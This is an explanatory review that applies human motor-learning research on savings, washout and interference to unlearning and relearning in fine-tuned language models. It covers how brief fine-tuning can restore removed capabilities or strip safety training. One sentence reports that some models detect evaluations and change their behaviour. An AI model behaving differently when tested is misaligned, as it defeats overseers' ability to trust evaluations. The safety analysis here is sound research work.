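# What motor learning research on interference and savings predicts about unlearning and relearning in fine-tuned models

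## Motor adaptation tasks, fine-tuning and the terms that link them

Motor adaptation is the way people correct their movements after something has thrown them off in a consistent direction. Someone who puts on prism glasses, which shift the scene sideways, will miss a cup they reach for, but will hit it after some practice. When the glasses come off, they miss to the other side for a while before reaching normally again. In laboratory versions of this experiment, people who meet the same disturbance again after returning to normal often adapt faster than they did the first time.

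Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, give an unusually clean case of people relearning faster after their ordinary reaching had stopped showing any effect of the earlier practice. Forty people learned to control a cursor that moved at 30° to their hand, and at one point in the session they made 800 ordinary reaches with the disturbance switched off. By the end of those reaches, the average leftover correction was 0.00°. Yet ten trials into the next exposure they had made 81% of the full correction, compared with 63% at the same point the first time.

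Language models raise a similar puzzle. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests or to stop producing certain facts, and the model passes the tests, but a little further training brings the old behaviour back. Motor learning researchers have argued for decades about what fast relearning proves, so their results might help predict how such models behave. The two fields share several terms but don't always mean the same thing by them.

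### Two ways to disturb a reach

In a visuomotor rotation task, a person slides a hand they can't see across a table to move a cursor on a screen. At first the cursor moves in the same direction as the hand. Then the experimenter rotates the cursor's path by, say, 30° anticlockwise, so that a reach straight at the target sends the cursor 30° wide, and the person has to learn to reach 30° clockwise of the target. This takes no new muscular skill. Krakauer (2009) points out in *Motor Learning and Consolidation* that people have been moving their arms rightward all their lives, and must learn which familiar movement now goes with which place on the screen.

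A force-field task disturbs the arm itself. In Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's *Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (1994), eight people gripped the handle of a light robot arm and made 10 cm reaches. The robot's motors pushed on the hand with a force *f* = *Bv*, where *v* is the hand's velocity and *B* is a fixed matrix that sets the strength and direction of the push, so the force was zero when the hand was still and grew with its speed. The first reaches bent badly, but they straightened over about a thousand movements. Many later versions of the task push at right angles to the hand's motion.

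On occasional trials the motors stayed off without warning, and the hand swerved the opposite way, roughly mirroring the first errors. This swerve, called an aftereffect, means that people had learned to predict the force and were still compensating for it. If they had only stiffened their arms, their hands would have gone straight.

### One session from start to finish

Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013), in *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, used a session close to the standard design. People made 40 baseline reaches to a single target, then 80 with a 30° rotation. By the end of those 80, they were still about 7° short of a full correction. One group of ten then made 200 reaches with the rotation switched off. Their first reaches missed in the opposite direction, and correcting those errors brought them back to baseline. The rotation then returned for another 80 trials,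 and the researchers compared the two learning curves.

The 200 trials in the middle are the washout, which is training that returns behaviour to baseline after a person has learned an adaptation. Kitago and colleagues call any return to baseline "unlearning", but machine-learning researchers use that word for something else, so "washout" is the safer term when discussing people.

Of their other three groups, one made 200 reaches with no visual feedback, one sat idle for about twelve minutes, and one made 200 reaches in an error clamp. The clamp locks the cursor onto the straight line to the target, so every reach looks perfect whatever the hand does. Reaching returned to baseline after washout, missing feedback and the clamp, while the idle group kept part of its correction. When the rotation came back, the idle group relearned clearly faster, the washout group somewhat faster (just short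 of statistical significance), and the no-feedback and clamp groups no faster. Reaches that look equally normal can therefore accompany quite different states of memory.

In force-field tasks the clamp is physical. The robot confines movement to a narrow channel, and the experimenter measures how hard the person pushes against its walls. A person who still pushes sideways is still compensating for the force. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, held sideways movement below 0.6 mm this way. A different method, also called a clamp, does nearly the reverse job. Avraham and Ivry (2025), in *Interference Underlies Attenuation upon Relearning in Sensorimotor Adaptation*, fixed the cursor's path 15° to one side of the target, told people they couldn't control it, and asked them to ignore it. That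 constant error makes people adapt anyway.

### What people do on purpose and what happens to them

That last effect depends on a distinction, used throughout the motor literature, between explicit strategy and implicit adaptation. A person using an explicit strategy deliberately re-aims to counter a disturbance they have noticed. In implicit adaptation, errors recalibrate movement without the person's intention or awareness.

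Krakauer describes an experiment, run with Pietro Mazzoni, in which an explicit strategy conflicted with implicit adaptation. The researchers told people about a 45° rotation and how to counter it by aiming at the neighbouring target, 45° away. The strategy worked at once, but over the following trials the cursor drifted steadily away from the intended target. Implicit adaptation was correcting the gap between where people aimed and where the cursor went, even though the strategy depended on that gap. The participants were frustrated and did not know they were adapting.

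Researchers can estimate the shares by asking people where they are aiming and subtracting the aim from the hand's actual direction. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, twelve people who had learned to correct for a 45° rotation were re-aiming by about 28° at the end of the first day, leaving about 17° for implicit adaptation. Four days later the split had hardly changed. The implicit share may itself have more than one component. *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution* divides it into a part that affects which movement a person selects and a part that affects how they carry it out.

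The split makes a return to baseline harder to interpret. When a rotation abruptly reverses, the hand soon points roughly straight ahead, but *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* raises the possibility that a strategy is then cancelling an implicit correction that still pulls the other way, so that the two add up to about zero.

### Weights, training and unlearning

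A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. What it computes depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers, usually billions of them. Training begins with a loss, a number that is high when the model gave a low probability to the text that really came next. The gradient is the list of how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

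new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each such move is called a step, and training consists of many steps. Training and motor adaptation share some mathematics as well as vocabulary. In the standard equations for adaptation, people correct their next reach in proportion to the last error, and Kitago and colleagues note that the same equations follow from gradient descent on the squared movement error.

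Pretraining is the long first phase of training, on an enormous body of text, and it gives the model most of its abilities. Fine-tuning trains the same weights further on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety fine-tuning uses examples of the conduct developers want, such as declining to help with a weapon. A small amount of later fine-tuning can often reverse its effects.

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or a capability from a trained model. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), defines the ideal result as a model whose outputs match those of one retrained from scratch without the material. Retraining is usually too expensive, so developers approximate it. Gradient ascent runs the training rule backwards on the unwanted text to make that text less probable. Other methods train the model to answer "I don't know". Ren and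 colleagues distinguish methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that aim only to suppress its expression, and they report growing evidence that many methods meant to remove knowledge only suppress it.

To find out which has happened, researchers use a relearning test, in which they briefly fine-tune the model after forgetting or unlearning and measure how quickly and how fully the lost material returns.

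### Four kinds of comeback

"It came back" can describe at least four different results.

Retention is performance that is still present before any relearning begins. Krakauer complains that the literature confuses it with savings, and shows how large the error can be. Five minutes after people learned a 30° rotation, about half of the correction was already present on their first new reach, but this head start doesn't measure how fast they learned afterwards. *Automatic learning mechanisms for flexible human locomotion*, a walking study, still groups the two, giving the traditional definition of savings as smaller initial errors, faster relearning and smaller aftereffects. A good reason to separate them is that, in experiments by Hadjiosif and colleagues, the part of adaptation that people relearned faster was not the part that lasted until the next day.

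Savings, strictly, means faster learning the second time, measured against a first-time learner who starts from the same performance. That last condition is a matched start, and Zarahn, Weston and colleagues, in *Explaining savings for visuomotor adaptation*, also note that savings are simpler to assess when the errors at the start of both rounds are equal. The usual measure goes back to Hermann Ebbinghaus, who, as Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, recount, expressed memory as the study time saved relative to the first time:

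savings = 1 − (relearning steps / first-time steps)

In *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, lists took an average of 31.22 repetitions to learn and 21.33 to relearn a day later, a savings of about 32%. By the same calculation, savings after 31 days were about 4%.

Suppose a model takes 200 steps to learn a set of facts to 90% accuracy. Unlearning then lowers its accuracy to 40%, and getting back to 90% takes 50 steps. A first-time learner passes 40% at step 120 and needs another 80 steps to reach 90%, so the fair figure for savings is 1 − 50/80, or about 38%. Comparing the 50 steps with the full 200 would give 75%, which is too high because it includes the advantage from accuracy the model retained after unlearning.

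Even with a matched start, the model may have learned the format of the questions and not the facts. Researchers therefore use a never-exposed control, a model or learner that never had the target material, to show how long first-time learning takes. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, built one using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". In one training history, a small language model saw that statement. In the control history, it saw "Myrorak" and "zoridium" only separately. After further training on other facts had caused some forgetting, relearning the taught facts took about 0.69 fewer steps than learning them for the first time in the control, which took just under four. Zhou puts the saving at about 18%. Because the forgetting was only partial, the taught facts started slightly ahead, and the step count doesn't subtract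 that lead. Zhou's main measure, the gain from each fact's own starting point, does subtract it and still favours the taught facts.

Savings can also come out negative. Attenuation upon relearning is weaker learning the second time, and Avraham and Ivry find it in implicit adaptation.

Spontaneous recovery is the return of an earlier learned response without renewed training on it. Smith and colleagues had 14 people learn one force field and then, briefly, its opposite, until their sideways force was about zero. They then clamped the error. Within 10 to 20 trials people were pushing against the first field again, and the push then slowly faded. Smith and colleagues proposed that one fast and one slow learning process explain this, and their proposal has shaped much of the later theory. Zhou's model showed a pattern that fits the definition, although Zhou uses a different name for it. The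 advantage of the taught facts shrank for about the first hundred steps of training on other material, then partly grew back as that training continued.

The fourth result rarely comes up in a standard motor session. A researcher can retrain a model on some of the facts it has lost and then test it on the others. If those return too, something the facts share has come back, which the researcher could not detect by counting training steps on the retrained facts. The closest parallel in motor learning is probably generalisation. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi found aftereffects in a part of the workspace where people had never felt the force, but this was initial learning spreading to new places, and no one had forgotten anything.

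### When one lesson meets another

Most of the remaining terms concern conflict between memories. Suppose someone learns rotation A and then the opposite rotation B. If learning A makes learning B slower or less complete, the earlier learning has caused anterograde interference. If learning B damages the memory of A, the later learning has caused retrograde interference. Testing A again does not cleanly separate the two, since a poor result could mean that B erased A, that B now blocks access to A, or that the aftereffect of B is pushing the hand the wrong way. Krakauer treats erasure and blocked access as very hard to tell apart by experiment. Ren and colleagues ask much the same question about models, in terms of removal or suppression.

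Reconsolidation is the hypothesis that recalling a stored memory makes it briefly changeable before it stabilises again, so that new learning in that window could rewrite the old memory.

### Lining up the two kinds of session

The mapping between terms below is an inference from these definitions, and neither field has established it. It has two versions because a model can learn, lose and relearn either a capability or the safety behaviour.

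| Phase of a motor session | If the capability is what the model learned | If the safety behaviour is what the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A model that never had the material | The pretrained model |
| First learning | Pretraining | Safety fine-tuning |
| Washout | Safety fine-tuning or unlearning | Fine-tuning that strips out the refusals |
| Relearning | Later fine-tuning that restores the capability | A second round of safety fine-tuning |

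Savings in the middle column help anyone trying to restore a dangerous capability, while savings in the right-hand column help a developer restore refusals that someone has removed from a model.

The washout row is the weakest match. Washout in a motor session restores ordinary conditions, whereas safety fine-tuning teaches the model to refuse, which it did not reliably do before. That is arguably closer to learning an opposite rotation, in which case findings on interference would be the better guide.

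People also notice a disturbance and form a plan, which a stored model cannot do, and some of their savings may just be memory of the plan. A running model is a less simple case. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release, some models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A model that behaves well because it has detected a test has not been through anything like washout.

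Time also affects people and models differently. Hadjiosif and colleagues measured that part of what people learn about a rotation fades within a minute, and researchers think that other parts of skill learning need hours or a night's sleep. A stored model does not change over time, and it loses what it learned only when someone trains it on something else. Running the model leaves its weights unchanged, so recall alone cannot make what it learned temporarily modifiable, as reconsolidation requires.

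This stability makes models easier to experiment on. Zhou could start a separate relearning run for every fact from the same saved weights, and gave each run a fresh optimiser (the part of the training software that keeps running averages of recent gradients), so any savings had to come from the weights. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech networks and a forgotten language, swapped blocks of layers between networks with different histories to locate the relearning advantage, an experiment that can't be done on a person who has just washed out a rotation.

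## Experiments on people: when relearning is faster and when it is slower

Researchers have argued for more than a decade over whether people relearn quickly because they remember what to do or because their automatic recalibration has become faster. To separate the possible causes, they have had to use instructions, timing and false feedback.

### Remembering what to do

If people relearn quickly because they remember a strategy, rushing them should remove the advantage. Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015) tested this with 24 people in *The Influence of Movement Preparation Time on the Expression of Visuomotor Learning*. Each person heard four tones, half a second apart, and had to start reaching on the fourth. On 80% of trials the target appeared with the first tone, which left a second and a half to prepare. On the rest it jumped to the other side of the screen about 300 milliseconds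 before the reach was due. The researchers adjusted that interval for each person to leave barely enough time to react.

Ten of the 24 participants experienced a 30° rotation once. Their unhurried reaches levelled off after about 30 trials, while their hurried reaches improved much more gradually. One person had countered the rotation by the third trial, slipped back towards the old direction on the fourth, when hurried, and was correct again on the fifth. After the rotation ended, unhurried reaches returned to normal but hurried ones kept missing, as expected if applying a strategy takes time that implicit adaptation doesn't need.

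The other 14 people experienced the same rotation on two consecutive days. They learned faster on the second day, but only in reaches they had time to prepare. Haith and colleagues suggest that savings may therefore depend on declarative memory, the kind a person can put into words. The evidence that hurried reaches showed no savings is thin, because the researchers measured learning speed over the first five reaches to the target, only one of which was hurried, and had to leave four people out of that analysis.

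Avraham and Ivry cite both Haith's study and a 2015 study by Morehead and colleagues as evidence that savings in these tasks come largely from recalling a strategy that worked.

Such a memory forms with very little practice. In *Formation of a long-term memory for visuomotor adaptation*, Huberdeau, Haith and Krakauer (2015) gave four groups of ten people between 2 and 39 trials of a 30° rotation and tested them the next day. A control group of ten made only ordinary reaches on the first day.

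| Rotation trials on day one | Correction reached on day one | Advantage over the control group on day two |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.8° | Brief, and not significant over the early trials |
| 5 | 17.0° | Significant, but lasted only a few trials |
| 10 | 23.0° | Significant, and lasted until learning levelled off |
| 39 | 26.8° | Significant, and lasted until learning levelled off |

The researchers compared the groups on reaches two to six, because the first reach shows retention, not learning. On that first reach, the five-trial group was 1.5° off baseline and the control group was 2.0° off, so the two groups started at nearly the same point. A first rotation of only 15° also produced savings, as did a break of five minutes instead of a night, but five trials of the opposite rotation did not.

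Huberdeau and colleagues conclude that people quickly retrieved the state they had reached the day before. In support of this, people who had practised for only a few trials were ahead for only a few trials, as if they had returned to where they left off and then had to learn the rest. Thirty more trials of successful reaching did not increase the advantage, which counts against the older idea that people must repeat a successful movement many times before they can recall it. But the study measured only where the hand went, so it is an inference that people were recalling a conscious strategy.

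With enough practice, people might also come to apply a strategy without thinking, as they recall the answer to a multiplication they once had to work out. The strategy would then show up in hurried reaches and look implicit. Huberdeau and colleagues argued in 2019 that practice does make strategies automatic in this way. If so, preparation time is a less reliable way to tell explicit from implicit learning in well-practised people.

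### Better strategy, weaker implicit adaptation

Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021), in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects*, measured strategic and implicit learning in the same people. Twenty-four participants learned a 45° cursor rotation, went through a long washout and were then exposed to the rotation again. On some trials, the researchers hid the cursor and told participants to drop any strategy and reach straight for the target. Any remaining deviation from the target was, in principle, due to implicit learning.

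Early in the second round, people's hands were 18.7° closer to the full correction than at the same point in the first. The effect size was *d* = 1.05, where *d* is the average change divided by how much that change varied from person to person (0.8 is conventionally large). But implicit adaptation, measured in a block of reaches without a cursor straight after each round, was 3.5° smaller the second time (*d* = −0.70).

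One result didn't fit because it looks like implicit savings. On the cursorless trials mixed into the early part of the second round, people deviated 2.8° more than in the first round. Avraham and colleagues suspect that people didn't fully switch off their strategy on those trials, since they had to keep switching it on and off and were using more of it the second time.

They therefore gave 16 people the fixed 15° false feedback that Avraham and Ivry later reused, which gave them no reason to use a strategy. All said afterwards that they had aimed at the target throughout, and none had noticed their hand drifting. Adaptation was again weaker in the second round, by 3.3° late in learning (*d* = −0.90) and by 5.0° in the aftereffect (*d* = −0.94). Another 16 people received the same false feedback for the whole session, without a washout, and their adaptation held steady, so fatigue probably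 did not cause the weakening.

In an online version with 48 people, the aftereffect was also smaller the second time (*d* = −0.60). Avraham and Ivry replicated the result in 2025 with 44 more people (*d* = −0.57).

The team knew of no earlier report of this weakening and wondered whether researchers had missed it because they were looking for savings. They reexamined 13 experiments from nine papers and found that implicit adaptation was weaker the second time in most of them, usually by a moderate amount or more. The experiments in which it was moderately stronger all alternated between strategy and no-strategy trials, the design that had caused problems in the team's own first experiment.

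### The case for implicit savings

People might relearn faster because they remember the correction, or because they have become more responsive to errors they have met before. These explanations are hard to separate, because anyone who learns a rotation both sees the errors and practises the movement that removes them.

Leow and colleagues (2016), in *Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error*, separated the experience of errors from practice of the movement that corrects them. When someone has adapted to an anticlockwise rotation and the experimenter suddenly switches it off, their next reaches miss on the clockwise side, as they would at the start of a clockwise rotation, even though they have never practised the correction for one. If the experimenter removes the first rotation gradually, those errors hardly occur. Leow and colleagues varied how the rotation was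 removed and, independently, whether people had repeated the successful movement. They found that earlier errors were both necessary and sufficient for savings, and that repeating the movement was neither.

That is good evidence against one kind of recall, the return of a movement ingrained by repetition. It is weaker evidence that *implicit* adaptation speeds up, because people can also notice errors and think about them. Someone who has seen the cursor veer clockwise may work out what to do faster when it happens again.

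Yin and Wei's 2020 study, often cited as evidence for implicit savings, has a similar problem. According to Avraham and colleagues, people who had first adapted under conditions that favour implicit learning, such as false feedback they had to ignore, later learned an ordinary 30° rotation faster than people without that training. But an abrupt 30° rotation also encourages people to use a strategy, which could explain the gain. Yin and Wei also had a comparison group that learned the same rotation twice and reported its aim before every reach. Avraham and colleagues point out that the implicit part of this group's learning was smaller the second time, which is some evidence against implicit savings.

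In Coltman, Cashaback and Gribble (2019), *Both fast and slow learning processes contribute to savings following sensorimotor adaptation*, 46 people learned the same force field twice with a five-minute break in between, and compensated for more of the force early in the second round. The researchers then fitted Smith and colleagues' model, in which a fast process learns and forgets quickly while a slow one does both gradually. When they fitted it to each person separately, only the fast process had a higher learning rate in the second round. But some of those fits were implausible, because they implied that people forgot everything between trials or nothing at all. When the researchers instead fitted averages from 10,000 resampled groups, both processes had higher learning rates in the second round.

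Other researchers have linked the slow process to implicit learning, which would make this a case of implicit savings. But that link comes from rotation experiments, and Coltman and colleagues knew of no direct way to check it in a force field. The result also depends on which of two fitting methods one trusts, so it is suggestive at best.

Albert, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems*, make a more serious challenge, because they question what a drop in implicit adaptation means. They propose that strategy and implicit adaptation often learn from the same error, the gap between cursor and target. A better strategy closes the gap sooner and leaves less error for implicit adaptation to work on. Once learning has levelled off,

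implicit adaptation = *p* × (rotation − strategy)

where *p* is a number between 0 and 1 that grows with how strongly the implicit process responds to error and how well it retains what it has learned.

In a hypothetical experiment with a 30° rotation, a person has a *p* of 0.5 and uses a strategy worth 5°, so implicit adaptation settles at 12.5°. On the second exposure, the implicit process has become more sensitive, raising *p* to 0.6, but the person also remembers a strategy worth 15°, so implicit adaptation settles at 9°. An experimenter would record weaker implicit adaptation even though the implicit process had improved.

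Albert and colleagues found evidence of this competition. They reanalysed an earlier dataset in which people faced rotations of 20°, 40° or 60°. Implicit adaptation stayed at around 10° in all three groups, while strategy grew almost as fast as the rotation. They then introduced a 60° rotation in four steps to 37 new people, who used less strategy and whose implicit adaptation grew with each step. They accept that the rule has limits, because implicit adaptation also responds to a second kind of error when the screen shows several landmarks.

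Competition could explain the weakening in Avraham's first experiment, where people were free to re-aim. It can't easily explain the second, where people weren't using a strategy and the error stayed at 15° whatever they did. So the challenge removes some of the evidence for weaker implicit relearning, but not the best of it. Hadjiosif and colleagues, however, count Albert's study as one that isolated implicit adaptation and found savings in it, which left two careful studies with opposite results.

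### One part that speeds up and one that doesn't

Hadjiosif and colleagues suggest that both answers are right because implicit adaptation has two parts. In the rotation experiments already described, they sometimes made participants hold still for 60 seconds before the next reach. They classed the correction that disappeared during that minute as short-lived and the rest as lasting.

By the tenth trial, the short-lived part supplied 22% of the full correction in first learning and 52% in relearning. The lasting part was about 10 percentage points lower in relearning. People relearned faster overall because the short-lived part increased by more than the lasting part decreased.

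A further experiment, with 40 people in the analysis, tested whether the short-lived part was implicit. The researchers told people to aim straight at the target just before and after the one-minute pause. The short-lived implicit part again showed savings, of about 13 percentage points. Strategy showed none, but the task was set up to discourage strategy, so it couldn't have revealed much of an explicit effect. The lasting implicit part was 4 points higher the second time, which was indistinguishable from no change. Only the savings appeared in both rounds of testing, so the evidence for the slowdown is weaker.

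The team then trained 25 people and found that a day later they had kept an average of 8.9° of a 30° correction. People with more lasting adaptation on the first day kept more of the correction (a correlation of 0.71), while the amount of short-lived adaptation did not predict how much they kept. Smith, one of the three researchers, concludes in Harvard SEAS's *Short-term motor memories boost speed of relearning movement, coordination* that people must have some way of adjusting how fast they learn that is separate from the memories themselves. After an hour of washout, the correction was gone but people could still rebuild it quickly.

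The two-part account also explains why laboratories might disagree. Short-lived adaptation fades with a time constant of about 20 seconds. With one target and a reach every three seconds, 86% of it survives from one reach to the next. With eight targets at the same pace, a person returns to each target every 24 seconds, and 30% survives. Avraham's experiments used four targets, which would leave about 55% at that pace. Hadjiosif and colleagues argue that the longer gaps between reaches to the same target suppressed the short-lived part, which shows savings, and exposed the part that doesn't. They couldn't confirm this because Avraham and colleagues had not reported the time between reaches. They add that older studies with one or two targets tended to find clear savings, while those with four to eight found less or none.

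Spacing alone can't explain why implicit adaptation is weaker during relearning. When Avraham and Ivry kept the targets the same but removed all feedback during washout, implicit adaptation was no weaker the second time (*d* = −0.04). Something people experience during an ordinary washout therefore interferes with relearning.

Hadjiosif's measurements also cast doubt on older evidence for savings. After 40 washout trials, people's ordinary reaches were only 1.3° off baseline, but after a minute's pause they were 4.9° off, because a short-lived correction in one direction had been masking a lasting one in the other. Zarahn and colleagues had reported savings of about 20% of the rotation after a 40-trial washout, the point at which Hadjiosif and colleagues found leftover adaptation of about 15%. Much of the reported savings may therefore have been retained adaptation rather than faster learning.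 This problem does not affect the savings that Hadjiosif and colleagues found after 800 washout trials.

### Different ways back to baseline

The way people return to normal reaching also affects later relearning. Kitago and colleagues found marginal savings (*p* = 0.06) after ordinary washout, but no detectable savings after the same number of reaches without feedback or with clamped errors.

This is hard to explain if memories simply fade with each movement. Kitago and colleagues suggest that people realize the situation has changed when they make sudden errors at the start of washout, but not when their errors simply disappear. Those who notice the change go back to their old habits and leave the new learning intact, to be used again when the rotation returns.

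A later experiment, reported in *Protection of savings by reducing the salience of opposing errors*, found nearly the opposite. Abrupt washout with large errors eliminated savings, whereas gradual washout or washout without feedback preserved them. Kitago's groups had only ten people each, so finding no savings after the no-feedback and clamp conditions is weak evidence that there were none. But a larger sample wouldn't by itself explain why abrupt washout left some savings in one laboratory and none in another. Researchers can't yet say reliably which kind of washout protects savings.

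### Where the dispute stands

The explicit part of savings is largely settled. When a task lets people re-aim, they remember how they did it and use that memory the next time. Hadjiosif and colleagues accept this, although the savings they found in their own work were implicit.

How implicit adaptation changes with relearning is still unsettled, but claims that it always weakens or always speeds up look wrong. It does weaken after an ordinary washout when people reach to several targets, which Avraham's group has shown in several samples with a method that leaves little room for strategy. It also seems able to speed up when people reach quickly and repeatedly to one target, though the evidence comes mainly from Hadjiosif's experiments, with some support from Albert's. The two-part account is the best available explanation of the conflict, but it was fitted to Avraham's result after that result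 was known. None of these studies tested it directly by running Avraham's false-feedback task with one target and with many, at a fixed pace, to see whether weakening turns into savings.

Recent papers still treat the mechanism of savings as undecided. *Savings in visuomotor learning are associated with connectivity changes*, a 2025 brain-imaging study, lists both faster recall of rewarded actions and greater sensitivity to past errors as possible causes. *Modeling human visuomotor adaptation with a disturbance observer framework*, from 2026, reproduces at least four forms of savings and describes the experimental findings as sometimes conflicting. The term "savings" probably names a result that several different processes can produce.

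### What this predicts for fine-tuned models

None of these researchers was writing about language models, but their results suggest that a model that quickly relearns something it had unlearned may not have kept the original memory intact.

Huberdeau's participants seem to have retrieved an earlier solution, while Hadjiosif's seem to have built a new one at a faster rate after the old one had gone. Both groups had a steep early learning curve, and nobody could tell from the curve alone which process produced it. Fast relearning in a model could be ambiguous in the same way. If unlearning only suppressed a set of facts, a little fine-tuning could make them accessible again. If it destroyed the facts but left the model's general grasp of the subject intact, gradient descent could rebuild them quickly from the examples in the relearning data.

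The motor results suggest two ways an experimenter could misread a model's relearning. Leow's participants showed savings for a correction they had never practised, because they had experienced the relevant errors. Comparing a model with a control that has seen nothing like the target material may therefore make its relearning look more like recovered memory than it is. A fairer control would have trained on similar material and made similar mistakes, without ever having learned the facts in question. Hadjiosif's 40-trial washout also suggests that learners whose behaviour matches at the start of relearning can still differ in ways that behaviour doesn't show. For example, a model that scores zero on one style of question may still answer another.

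Slow relearning wouldn't prove erasure either. In Hadjiosif's experiments, the part of adaptation that predicted what people retained the next day showed no savings. This shows that good retention and fast relearning don't always go together, although the division into short-lived and lasting memory doesn't itself carry over to a stored model.

The distinction matters in practice when the person doing the fine-tuning has only a few dangerous examples. They can recover the rest of the capability only if the model still holds it, whereas someone with a full set of examples can restore it quickly in either case.

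## Experiments on people: how one adaptation interferes with the next

How quickly people relearn an adaptation depends partly on what else they have learned. Practising against one disturbance can make it harder to adapt to the opposite one, and adapting to the opposite one can cancel the benefit of the earlier practice. Even ordinary reaching, with no disturbance, can weaken later adaptation.

### Two designs and what they can show

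In an A-then-B experiment, one group learns disturbance A and then its opposite, B, while a control group learns only B. If the first group learns B more slowly, learning A has caused anterograde interference.

In an A-B-A experiment, people learn A, then B, then A again, while a control group skips B. The control group usually relearns A faster than it first learned it. If the people who learned B don't, B may have damaged their memory of A, which would be retrograde interference. But B could also leave that memory intact and slow the second round of A through anterograde interference. Either effect would produce the same poor learning curve.

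Varying the time between A and B helps to separate the two. Many researchers think that a new memory is fragile at first and stabilizes over some hours, a process called consolidation. If so, B should do less damage to the memory of A the longer people wait before learning B. The anterograde effect of B on the second round of A shouldn't depend on how long ago people first learned A. Interference that shrinks as the gap grows is therefore evidence that the memory of A stabilized. A constant level of interference is harder to interpret, because a large anterograde effect could hide a smaller change in the memory of A.

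### A memory that seemed safe after four hours

The argument over consolidation in motor learning goes back to *Consolidation in Human Motor Memory* (Brashers-Krug, Shadmehr and Bizzi, 1996). People who learned a second motor task immediately after the first lost some of their gains on the first, but those who waited four hours did not. A 1997 follow-up, which also used force fields, estimated that people needed to wait about five and a half hours to avoid this loss.

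Caithness and colleagues (2004) couldn't reproduce this. In *Failure to Consolidate the Consolidation Theory of Learning for Sensorimotor Adaptation Tasks*, they tested both force fields and cursor rotations. Learning B removed the advantage on A whether people learned B five minutes or 24 hours after A. Other laboratories also had trouble reproducing the result, and in one joystick study the interference persisted even when the two tasks were a month apart.

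Krakauer, Ghez and Ghilardi, in *Adaptation to Visuomotor Transformations* (2005), suspected that earlier studies had failed to find consolidation because they left out washout. In the 1997 follow-up, people had made about 20 reaches with the robot's motors off before relearning A. Several of those studies had skipped this step, so the anterograde effect of B could have masked an intact memory of A.

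They tested the idea on 78 people, most of them in groups of six. Everyone learned a 30° rotation (A) by reaching to eight targets in turn, and one reach to each target made a cycle. Some groups then learned the opposite rotation (B). In the first experiment, people relearned A a week after first learning it, with no washout (blocks of ordinary reaches without a rotation). In the later experiments, they relearned A after two days, with washout before learning B and before relearning A.

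| Washout before relearning A | First training on A | When people learned B | Improvement on relearning A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 33 cycles | 5 minutes, 2.5 hours or 24 hours after A | Minimal |
| Yes | 33 cycles | 5 minutes after A | Some, but less than without B |
| Yes | 33 cycles | 24 hours after A | No detectable loss |
| Yes | 66 cycles | 5 minutes or 24 hours after A | No detectable loss |

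Waiting longer before B didn't help without washout, and interference tended to grow with the gap. When washout was included, longer gaps reduced interference, as Brashers-Krug had reported. Doubling the practice on A also protected it from interference, although people who practised twice as long ended with about the same error (4.5°, against 4.9°). The time people spent in the adapted state seems to have mattered more than how accurate they became.

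Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the memory of A probably survived in the first experiment too, and that B blocked access to it. They propose that people associate the task with the last rotation they experienced, and that a period of ordinary reaching weakens that association. They cite research on word pairs in which newer learning temporarily blocks recall of older pairs.

The washout experiments also measure savings better. In the first experiment, the control group began its second session with smaller errors than a beginner would make, so part of its improvement was retention. After washout, the control group's first errors were nearly as large as they had been originally (26.8° against 29.3°).

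But with six people per group, failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there was none. Caithness and colleagues had also tried washout and still found no consolidation. Krakauer and colleagues reply that the control group in that study, which never learned B, didn't relearn A significantly faster either, so there was no advantage for learning B to remove. This is a fair objection to the failed replication, but it doesn't add support for the original effect.

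Later work leaves both possibilities open. *Interference between competing motor memories* reports robust retrograde interference between opposite rotations that people learned with different arms. Where consolidation does make a memory harder to disrupt, the memory may still change. Mattar and Ostry (2007) trained people on a changing series of motor tasks over a month and found that their performance reflected a weighted average of everything they had practised, and that the weights on old learning kept shifting.

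### Slower learning or a worse starting point

A-then-B experiments avoid the problem of telling damage from blocked access, because nobody has to relearn A. Their results are still easy to misread, because someone who has just learned A begins B by correcting in the wrong direction and so makes bigger errors than a beginner. An experimenter who averages the first few trials will record interference even if the person is learning B at a normal rate.

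Sing and Smith (2010), in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, avoided this by comparing learning from the same starting point. Groups of 9 to 14 people practised a force field for 13, 41, 112, 230 or 369 trials and then switched to the opposite field. Once each group's sideways force had fallen to zero, the researchers compared the next 25 trials with the first 25 trials of learning A, which had also started from zero.

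Every group learned B more slowly than a beginner would have. The slowdown grew with practice on A but levelled off somewhere between 15 and 40 trials. Beyond that point, average progress on B over the 25 trials was about 53% lower than in first-time learning, and hundreds of extra trials of A made no detectable difference.

Another eight people practised a half-strength version of A for 230 trials. By the end they pushed with less force than the 13-trial group (1.5 newtons against 2.2), yet they later learned the full-strength B more slowly. The length of practice therefore had an effect separate from the force people reached. Sing and Smith attribute the slowdown to a slow learning process that still retains some of A after behaviour has returned to zero.

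*Different mechanisms contributing to savings and anterograde interference*, a study of Parkinson's disease, found that practice had a similar effect on rotations. Healthy participants learned B about as quickly as A after limited training on A, but made larger errors on B after extended training. Participants with Parkinson's disease showed little interference even after extended training.

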